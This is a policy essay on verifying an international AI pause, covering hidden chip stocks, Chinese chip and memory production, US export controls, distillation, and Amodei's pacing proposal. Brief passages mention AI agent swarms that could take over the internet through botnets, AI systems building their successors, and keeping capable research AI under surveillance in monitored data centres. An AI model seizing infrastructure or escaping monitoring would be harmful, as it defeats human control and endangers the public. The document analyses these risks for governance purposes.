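Some advocates of privacy-preserving equipment don't want to wait for it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) lists secure and affordable ways to check hardware among the necessary preparations, but it also recommends building an incomplete system early, so that governments can close the gaps quickly once they have the political will. Scher and Thiergart note that more access can often replace missing technology. Choussat and Khoja expect human inspection to allow time to develop better tools. The two camps therefore mostly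 disagree about how many secrets a government would surrender in the first years, and a frightened government might surrender more.

A strict pause would need less of this access than a slowdown. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest switching off any group of chips whose use inspectors cannot determine, and verifying that the chips stay off. Idle chips reveal no trade secrets, but their owners lose income and the public loses the services the chips provided.

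### Verifying limits on research

Inspectors would find it much harder to verify a ban on research into better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP, for around half of them. Eight H100s running at 50% of peak speed would complete 10²¹ FLOP in about three days. MIRI's draft would let anyone keep up to sixteen H100-equivalents without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters as small as eight H100s.

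Researchers eventually need more chips to learn which ideas matter, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones. This helps inspectors, as does the fairly small number of people they need to watch. Scher expects a legal ban to cut the total effort to 1–10% of its previous level because most people and companies obey the law, though he calls this figure speculative.

He lists 28 measures that could support a ban, many of them ordinary tools of law enforcement and intelligence. Governments could protect and pay whistleblowers, as the American financial regulator does. It offers informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Asylum for an informant's family might matter more in an authoritarian country. Inspectors could also interview researchers, a right that inspectors already have under the Chemical Weapons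 Convention.

Known AI companies could host permanent auditors, as every American nuclear power plant has had resident government inspectors since 1978. The companies could submit research plans in advance and let an AI system screen their code for forbidden methods. Inspectors could test new models for improvements that the declared training does not explain. Automatic screening could keep most of the code private, but each side would need to know that nobody had tampered with the screening system or left any code out.

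The Chemical Weapons Convention again offers a model for detecting secret projects. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse. No state has used this power, so it is unclear how well it would work against the United States or China.

These measures also intrude on private life more than counting chips does. They could involve monitoring researchers' work devices, searching their property and questioning the people close to them. Scher includes lie detectors, although scientists have not shown that these are reliable for screening.

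AI systems that can do research would be harder to find than human experts, because anyone can copy them and smaller ones may run on consumer hardware. But few people would object to constant surveillance of an AI system. It is therefore important to keep the most capable research systems inside monitored data centres from the start.

### How large a covert programme could be

Even if governments located 98.5% of existing chips, as Plan A expects, the remaining 1.5% could be a lot of computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the world stock simply as 20.2 million chips, without giving a unit. The figure probably means H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's total in that unit had passed 15 million by January 2026 and was growing quickly. On that assumption, 1.5% is 303,000 H100-equivalents. At 50% of peak speed, they perform

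303,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

These chips would reach MIRI's Strict Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.8 hours. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a hundred times the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, would take 38 days. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would prohibit only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, which the chips would reach in 76 days.

However, not all of the missing chips would belong to one violator. Astral Codex Ten also applies the 98.5% figure to China's chips alone. Epoch AI attributes about 1.12 million of the 20.2 million to China, so the missing 1.5% would be about 17,000. The table shows how much this difference matters.

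| Hidden H100-equivalents | Basis | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Roughly the smallest site that satellites reliably find | 2.3 days | 3.2 years |
| 17,000 | 1.5% of the recorded Chinese stock | 33 hours | 1.9 years |
| 100,000 | A very large hidden site | 5.6 hours | 116 days |
| 303,000 | 1.5% of the world stock | 1.8 hours | 38 days |
| 1,000,000 | Rough upper limit from public records | 33 minutes | 12 days |

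The last row comes from the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not assign to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of these, which would leave around a million unaccounted for worldwide. Public records thus fall well short of Plan A's 98.5%, which is a forecast of what governments could achieve with full access to company files.

The estimate for China may also be too low, because Epoch AI's total leaves out smuggled chips. The Center for AI Safety, which employs Choussat and Khoja and campaigns for stricter controls, cites an estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. That is about eight times the 17,000 in the table, and it excludes any undeclared domestic production. Inspectors who started from official sales figures could miss most of the hidden chips even if they accounted for every recorded one.

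The times in the table assume that all the hidden chips work on a single run without losing speed. Chips spread over many sites would be slower. A developer also needs compute for experiments. If the final run took about a tenth of the total compute, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, a programme with 303,000 chips would need roughly thirteen months for the whole project rather than 38 days. It could need less time if it already had a strong model or copied its methods from others.

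A programme of that size would be difficult to hide. If its chips used as much power as H100s, it would draw about 300 megawatts, around a sixth of the capacity that OpenAI reported at the end of 2025. A single site housing the whole programme would be thirty times the minimum size that satellites can reliably detect. Spreading it across many sites would involve more buildings, more electricity contracts and more people who could reveal it. Inspectors might also notice gaps in sales records, or well-known researchers who had stopped publishing and could not explain what they were working on.

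A programme with 17,000 chips would leave far fewer of these traces, and its secrecy might depend on a few hundred people keeping quiet. The Soviet biological weapons programme was far larger, and it still took a defector to prove that it existed.

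## China's own chip production

The estimate of 17,000 hidden chips excludes any that Chinese factories might make without declaring them, and outsiders are unsure how many the factories make openly. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have the combined computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for the same year, made mainly by TSMC, would match 23 million H100s.

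Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range is 6%. This comparison leaves out Huawei's Chinese rivals as well as Google, Amazon and AMD, but a broader count gives a similar result. Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026) cites a think tank that attributes 94% of the world's supply of AI chips in the first half of 2026 to the United States and 6% to China, apparently by value.

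### Huawei and its rivals

Huawei sells its AI chips under the name Ascend. The newest, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR has slower memory and suits the first stage of inference, when a model reads a request. The 950DT has high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and suits the later stage, when the model writes its answer. Both do 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of an H100. Huawei still makes the older 910C, largely from foreign parts.

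| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower type, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

The unit counts are Epoch AI's median estimates, and the last column divides Epoch's total among the chips according to their speed. This puts the 910C at about 80% of an H100's performance. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that researchers at DeepSeek found only 60%. Using that figure would lower the year's total to about 800,000.

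Ascend chips are even weaker at training, which a pause would restrict. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software is also much less mature than Nvidia's. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips, and plans to ship a system of 8,192 this year, although data may move slowly between distant parts of it. In July another company, Sugon, opened a cluster built for 100,000 Chinese-designed chips, so large clusters without American hardware already exist.

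City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, is three quarters ahead of schedule and should be ready in the first quarter of 2027. But *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei admitted, at the event where it announced this schedule, that supply could not keep up with demand. Nvidia is also improving faster than Huawei. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip next year to have 17.5 times the arithmetic speed of Huawei's, compared with about seven times now.

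The market research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, a 28% share. Nvidia led with 34%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Alibaba's chip unit had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. These shares imply a market of about two million chips, of which Cambricon sold roughly 100,000. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon had aimed for 500,000 in the whole year and needed factory capacity that Huawei also wanted.

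### Factories without the best machines

Huawei and many of its rivals depend on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe SMIC's lack of advanced capacity as a more immediate problem for China than chip design. Chipmakers label generations of manufacturing processes in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for denser circuits. SMIC's most advanced processes are in the 5–7 nm class.

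SMIC cannot buy EUV lithography machines, so it uses an older kind and prints the finest layers in several exposures, which makes production slower and more expensive. Its densest mass-production process fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chip. Epoch AI doubts that China's own advanced lithography machines will be ready before 2030 and expects SMIC to remain at roughly 5 nm until then.

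Yield, the share of chips that work, is also low. Production starts with wafers, discs of silicon that the factory cuts into individual pieces called dies. If defects are spread evenly, the share of working dies is

e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Suppose 70% of small phone dies of 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect rate, only 18% of dies the size of those in the 910C would work (665 square millimetres), compared with 35% for the smaller ones in the 950 (about 400). Since more of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, each wafer would supply more than three times as many good ones. This is probably why Huawei shrank them.

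SMIC also makes chips slowly. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of work on the wafer to the finished package. A comparable chip at TSMC takes about three months.

Huawei hopes to get around the lithography problem by stacking two layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre in a phone chip this year, but the first Ascend chip to use the technique is not due until 2030. Stacking makes poor yields worse because both layers have to work. At a yield of 70%, about half of all pairs would be good. The equivalent yield for a very large AI die is 12%, which would leave only about one good pair in a hundred. China can still import most of the machines that bond the layers together.

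### The memory shortage

For now, Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the tightest limit on Huawei's output. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, cites a Reuters report that only 20% to 30% of the HBM3E chips from CXMT, China's biggest memory maker, are usable. For SK Hynix, the market leader, the share is about 70%. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E, an advanced generation of HBM, performed more like the previous generation. Huawei, Cambricon and two other companies raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% in September as memory became more expensive.

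China's AI chip production has relied partly on stockpiled foreign components. Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in late 2024, shortly before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the supply to run out this year. Huawei also accumulated more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC, according to figures from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis reported by The Decoder. Huawei's 910C chip uses two dies, so that would be enough for about 1.45 million chips. Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what China could make alone.

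Even Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026 may be too high. As of 28 October, the Chinese memory maker CXMT expected to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) found that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT may be supplying Huawei with an older type of HBM, but Huawei does not disclose who makes its memory.

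Production should grow. CXMT is building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai and several memory factories. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it could make chips equivalent to around one million H100s in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output that year. A rough calculation with optimistic assumptions gives 12 to 18 million in 2030.

### Why the estimates disagree

IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) relays Bloomberg's report that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies this year. Each chip contains two dies, so that is up to about 800,000 chips. The 1.6 million figure is therefore not comparable to Epoch AI's 1.5 million, which does not count dies.

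Capacity is also different from output. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) puts China's output of relatively advanced chips in February at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably per month. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC alone would have capacity for 45,000 a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Both may be right if SMIC leaves machines idle or if the two sources define "advanced" differently. SemiAnalysis calculates that if all of that capacity went to Ascend chips, China could make tens of millions of dies a year but would not have enough memory for them.

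| Estimate | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 572,000 | Huawei chips shipped in China, January to June 2026 | IDC, in Global Times |
| 1.5 million | Huawei chips produced in 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Up to 1.6 million | Huawei dies planned for 2026 | Bloomberg, in IEEE ComSoc |
| 5 million | China's shipments of high-end AI chips in 2026 | TrendForce, in Global Times |
| Tens of millions | Ascend dies a year if Huawei got all of SMIC's advanced capacity | SemiAnalysis |

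Even sales by a listed American company are hard to determine. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said this year that "we have now dropped to zero" in China, yet IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips there in six months. He may have meant only advanced chips that Nvidia sells directly.

### Beijing's preference for domestic chips

China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) reports that Chinese companies need their government's approval to import even the Nvidia chips that American rules allow. The clearest example is the H200, a chip similar to the H100 with faster memory. By May, the US government had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. President Trump said China had not approved the purchases because "they want to develop their own".

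Fudan University's commentary on the May summit puts more of the blame on the American terms. The chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which raised fears of tampering, and Washington would have taken a share of the revenue. The commentary also says Beijing is unlikely to build critical infrastructure on a supply another government can interrupt. Domestic designers already accounted for more than 41% of shipments in 2025.

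Beijing's caution has left China with much less computing power than it could have had. Ten companies buying 75,000 H200s each would have added about 750,000 H100-equivalents, almost as much as everything Huawei will make this year. A government that put the race to AGI above everything else would probably have taken them. One that expected to need chips during a long confrontation might not, and it would also have reason to protect its factories in any negotiation over a pause. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that industry observers call the move to domestic chips irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls.

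### Less leverage over a violator

If China broke a pause, the United States and its partners could stop selling it chips, memory and chipmaking machines. This would slow the growth of China's chip stock but not reduce the stock itself, because China would keep its factories and every chip it had already installed.

China would not need to match American output to do something dangerous. Chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s, running at 50% of peak speed, would complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 26 days. Huawei's weaker software might double that time. Cutting off China's chip supply after inspectors noticed the run would be too late to stop it. The threat of a cut-off would mostly deter a government that cared about its supply of chips in later years.

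The threat still has some force because Huawei can't yet replace foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But the United States already bans HBM sales to China, so it has less left to cut off. Washington might have more influence if it allowed HBM sales in return for compliance, since it could then threaten to stop them.

### Counting from the factory floor

Unlike Nvidia chips, Ascend chips that go from SMIC to Chinese data centres never pass through foreign customs or appear in a foreign company's accounts. To count them independently, inspectors would have to start inside the factory, recording how many wafers go in and how many working chips come out.

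Low yields make it harder to verify how many chips a factory produces. If a factory reported that 30% of its dies worked when 33% did, it could hide one chip for every ten it declared. At Huawei's 2026 volume, that would be about 88,000 H100-equivalents. By comparison, a 1.5% gap in the recorded Chinese stock would leave 17,000 unaccounted for, about a fifth as many. Inspectors would have to test or destroy the rejected dies as well as count the good ones.

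Records from the memory plants offer a second check on the number of finished processors, since each 950DT needs four stacks of HBM. This would work less well for the 950PR, whose memory probably resembles a type that factories also make in large quantities for phones.

A count would also have to include unfinished chips. If China makes 1.5 million chips a year and each takes eight months to make, about a million would be in production on the day an agreement took effect.

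### A short list of places

Very few factories can make these parts. For processors, inspectors would start with SMIC's advanced lines and the factories Huawei is building. For memory, Tom's Hardware lists two CXMT factories in Hefei and one in Beijing, others under construction, the packaging plant in Shanghai, and XMC's small HBM line in Wuhan. A few packaging companies join the processors and memory together. In total, there are probably a few dozen sites at most, whereas the world has at least 10,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts.

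Satellites can show a new factory being built, but not whether it makes AI chips or phone chips, since SMIC uses similar processes for both. Inspectors would need to go inside, where they might learn yields and manufacturing methods that China regards as secrets. The number of factories to inspect is also growing. According to the Nikkei report, China wants to raise its advanced output to 100,000 wafers within one to two years and add another 500,000 by 2030, partly at companies that do not yet make such chips.

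### If output doubles or stalls

If Huawei's output doubled every year from 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, it would reach about 3.5 million in 2028 and 14 million in 2030. That is within the range of Epoch AI's optimistic calculation. If a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits production, output might still be near one million in 2028, because new Chinese HBM would do little more than replace the exhausted stockpile. Epoch AI's main estimate is much closer to this second scenario.

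| | Output doubles every year | Output stalls on memory |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of a cut-off | Loses most of its force within a few years | Remains useful, mainly through memory |
| H100-equivalents missed in 2028 if inspectors overlook 1.5% of production | 53,000 | 15,000 |
| Sites to watch | More processor, memory and packaging plants | A few memory plants that limit everything else |

On the doubling path, the same 1.5% would be 210,000 H100-equivalents in 2030 alone. Inspectors would need to become more accurate as production grew to keep the hidden stock from growing with it. A stall would make the memory plants the best place to count, but it would also make smuggled HBM more valuable, and those plants' records would not include chips built with smuggled HBM.

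### Is a deal easier now or later?

The case for an early deal is that China still depends on foreign supply, its unrecorded production is small, and inspectors would have few factories to get to know. American officials also seem more comfortable negotiating while the United States is ahead. According to Fudan University, Treasury Secretary Bessent said in May that the United States could discuss AI safety with China because "we are in the lead".

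China has an incentive to delay a pause, because an early freeze would lock in its disadvantage, as it would with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union accepted limits on its long-range missiles only after it had caught up with the United States, although better satellites had also made those limits easier to check. But a pause between near-equals may be less stable, because each side would have less time to respond to a violation.

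Waiting for China to match the United States in chips would take a long time. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, even if Chinese memory production grows quickly. By then China could have many millions of H100-equivalents that no foreign inspector had counted. Counting and leverage both favor acting early. The argument for waiting is that Beijing may be more willing to sign an agreement between equals, but better terms might persuade it sooner. For instance, a limit could leave China room to grow while American production slowed, though Washington would have to give up part of its lead.

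The two governments could also start counting production before agreeing on any limit. This would prevent years of unrecorded output from accumulating, without freezing China in second place. Beijing would still have a reason to refuse. An accurate count would reveal how much of its industry depends on foreign parts and who supplies them, which Washington could use to tighten its export controls.

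## Export controls and their effect on a pause

American export controls are the main limits that either the United States or China already enforces on the other's AI computing power. The United States designed them to keep China behind, whereas a pause would restrict both countries. Negotiators would have to decide whether to keep the controls, tighten them or give them up in exchange for concessions.

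### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, issued the first broad rules on AI chips on 7 October 2022. BIS said the rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make advanced chips critical for military advantage.

The 2022 rules restricted chips based partly on the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, whose links were slower. In October 2023 BIS replaced that test with one based on performance density, roughly a chip's computing performance relative to its size. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the new rules also extended licence requirements to 43 countries to prevent resale to China. The rules also covered more machines for making chips below 16 nm, apparently to match Japanese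 and Dutch restrictions.

In December 2024, the United States placed export controls on high-bandwidth memory, which is now the tightest limit on Huawei's output. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) notes that the same rule brought more foreign-made goods under American jurisdiction.

In its last days, the Biden administration issued two further rules. The AI Diffusion Rule, which ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* discusses, sorted importing countries into three tiers and would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless its designer has approved status or other evidence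 shows that it is not.

The Trump administration never enforced the Diffusion Rule and announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw it. It also changed its policy on chip sales to China more than once. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had made to comply with the existing rules, and in July it agreed to let them resume. In December it said it would also allow sales of the much faster H200. It had cleared around ten Chinese buyers by May 2026, but Beijing withheld its own approval, and in July an American official called H200 sales to China minimal.

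Congress has mostly pushed for tighter controls. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) describes Senate bills that would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China and have the Commerce Department track exported chips. Another proposal, the MATCH Act, would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales of chipmaking tools to China.

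### The rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced AI chips could often rent access to them in other countries. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that a data centre selling computing capacity was not exporting anything, since it shipped no goods, software or technology to its customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this guidance and calls the new rule restricting remote access a significant exception to it.

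The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who knowingly sends advanced chips to a data centre to get a licence if the centre will give Chinese companies "a significant volume of computing power". The same applies if the companies are based in Macau or in other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. The rule applies worldwide, and officials decide applications case by case. The bureau released it on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

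The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), at one data centre or across several that share work. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

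989 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

and the threshold equals about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a similar conversion, about 750.

At 50% of peak speed, 750 H100s would take 31 days to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the Strict Threshold in MIRI's draft, and more than forty years to complete one of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule can therefore obstruct frontier training, but it still lets Chinese companies rent enough computing power for runs that a strict pause would forbid.

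A data centre that already serves Chinese customers above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future supplies. If its customers change later, chips already installed may need a new authorisation. Exporters must keep records showing that the data centre has checked who owns its customers, and must treat missing information as a warning sign.

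The licence requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows its users. But nobody can confirm that a customer is using its chips for recommendations without knowing what the chips are computing, so the rule depends on some of the same unfinished tools as a pause.

Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, unless the recipient belongs to an American company that meets reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. It also notes that withdrawing the Diffusion Rule removed the export control on model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that chip factories now have fewer ways to show that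 an unapproved designer's processor is not an AI chip.

It is uncertain how long these controls will last. WilmerHale suggests that the rule may exceed the powers Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to obtain the additional powers. The administration is also divided. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) says that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the Commerce Department issued it.

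### How much computing power China has

Estimates of the American advantage in AI computing capacity differ by about a factor of two. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, puts the American share of the world's capacity at 75% and China's at 15%, a ratio of five to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at ten to one and growing. Chinese owners hold about 7% of the chips that Epoch AI has traced to an owner, but that total excludes smuggled chips.

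Smuggling could make China's stock of chips larger than recorded, though nobody knows by how much. The 140,000 smuggled chips estimated for 2024 would equal an eighth of the recorded stock if they were all H100s. American investigators also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China while renting out others in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

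Counts based on ownership also miss the chips that Chinese companies rent. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told ChinaTalk that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was among the largest customers of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He added that Malaysia had gained about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Three gigawatts could run roughly three million H100s, nearly three times China's recorded stock. Chinese companies' share of that capacity must be much smaller, because some of it belonged to Microsoft and other companies and not all of it held AI chips. But rented computing could be a large part of what Chinese developers use for training.

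The controls are not the only cause of the gap. Beijing could have obtained 750,000 H200s this year but has so far chosen not to. At least this year, China's shortage has also reflected its own policy.

### Distillation and the lag of Chinese models

The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps of between four and fourteen months. The narrowest gaps can look like parity. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Americans panicked in January 2025 when DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's reasoning model, o1. OpenAI had previewed o1 only four months earlier. The Los Angeles Times reports that the best Chinese models are now as capable as American ones by some measures, and often cheaper.

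These comparisons use models that outsiders can test. If American companies keep their strongest models to themselves for months, as Anthropic did for a time with Mythos, the real lag is longer than the lag measured this way.

Distillation may explain part of the small gap. In their September advisory, American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the capabilities of models such as Claude and GPT. China's Commerce Ministry answered that many AI companies use the technique and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. Chip controls hardly affect distillation, because a company using it needs the other model's answers more than it needs a large cluster. AI companies can restrict access to their models themselves. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said the company had barred firms majority-owned from China and other restricted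 regions, wherever those firms operate.

How much Chinese progress depends on American models matters for a pause as well as for competition. mtslive's *America First*, a self-described speculation, suggests measuring what proportion of each foreign release builds on the public capabilities of American models. A high proportion would support Kokotajlo's view that American restraint would slow China too. A successful campaign against distillation would lengthen the American lead, but it would also make Chinese progress less dependent on American progress, so an American slowdown would do less to slow China.

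### Amodei's proposal

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) is the best-known attempt to combine a slowdown with export controls. Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first is that AI has helped to build its own successors since roughly the summer of 2026, which has made progress drastically faster. The second is the July attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

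Amodei would let training continue, but he wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models are useful to study, and he believes that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment would greatly reduce the risk.

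His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives a team from an outside organisation, such as the evaluator METR, the same kind of access as its employees. The team checks safety practices and training as well as finished models, and reports incidents. Amodei compares it to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
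- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so this step needs government support.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

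The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* explains that the third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the SALT missile limits. The article objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Amodei concedes that developers might get around limits on inputs such as compute.

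Alongside these steps, he wants tighter restrictions on China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. He wants these restrictions to keep democracies as far ahead as possible and so give them "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively". TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, the source of that quotation, also reports that he thinks a global pause is unlikely.

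Amodei has since become more definite. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and restates the third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". It also proposes American legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

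Anthropic has a commercial interest in export controls, because they hold back competitors that often undercut its prices. That is a reason to check its forecasts, but it does not make its argument wrong.

### Spending a lead

A simple calculation shows why Amodei wants a larger lead. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *r* of the follower's speed. The follower draws level after

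L ÷ (1 − r) months.

During that time, the leader falls behind its original schedule by

(1 − r) × L ÷ (1 − r) = L months.

If a state slows down alone and its rival's speed does not change, it can delay dangerous capabilities by at most the length of its lead. A state with a seven-month lead could stop for seven months or work at half speed for fourteen, and either would delay those capabilities by seven months. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would require a lead of twelve to twenty-four months.

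In May, Anthropic forecast the same range if Washington closed the gaps in chip exports and cloud access and cracked down on distillation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. Otherwise, it expected Chinese laboratories to reach near-parity and both sides to neglect safety. Anthropic has a stake in these policies, and the lead it predicted is well above the average of the past few years.

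Even if controls can produce such a lead, the leader may not use it for safety. An American company that is a year ahead of China may still be only weeks ahead of another American company. Amodei's second step matters because, without limits that bind the whole industry, tighter controls would give the United States a longer lead but give its companies no reason to use it to slow down. So far, the Trump administration has more clearly supported lengthening the lead than slowing training.

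In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions the value of the lead, asking which capabilities the United States should lead in, by how much, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. He also asks why anyone should assume that Washington would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances unimportant. These questions are harder to answer for a long lead than a short one, because a rival that expects to lose decisively has more reason to take risks.

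### The Chinese objection

The *Global Times* complained that Amodei wants America to choke Chinese development first and negotiate afterwards. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto also quotes the newspaper's charge that the plan would "exclude China from the global AI governance system". That charge is weak, since Amodei explicitly proposes to negotiate with China. The complaint about the order is stronger, because if controls come first and succeed, China will be further behind when talks begin, and a pause agreed then would preserve the gap.

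Beijing could dismiss Amodei's plan as one businessman's opinion, but the November rule on rented chips would probably be harder to dismiss because it was a government action that came just before Trump met Xi. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or takes action over technology before such meetings, though the Commerce Department was also under pressure at home after reports that it had tolerated smuggling.

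Chip controls also do not change the follower's motives. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI. The outcome depends on how far apart the players are, how much the winner gains, how much harm a loss of control would do, and how sure the players are that there is a prize. Depending on these factors, both players pause, both race, both would pause if they could trust each other, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. In the last case, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and a smaller supply of chips does not change that decision.

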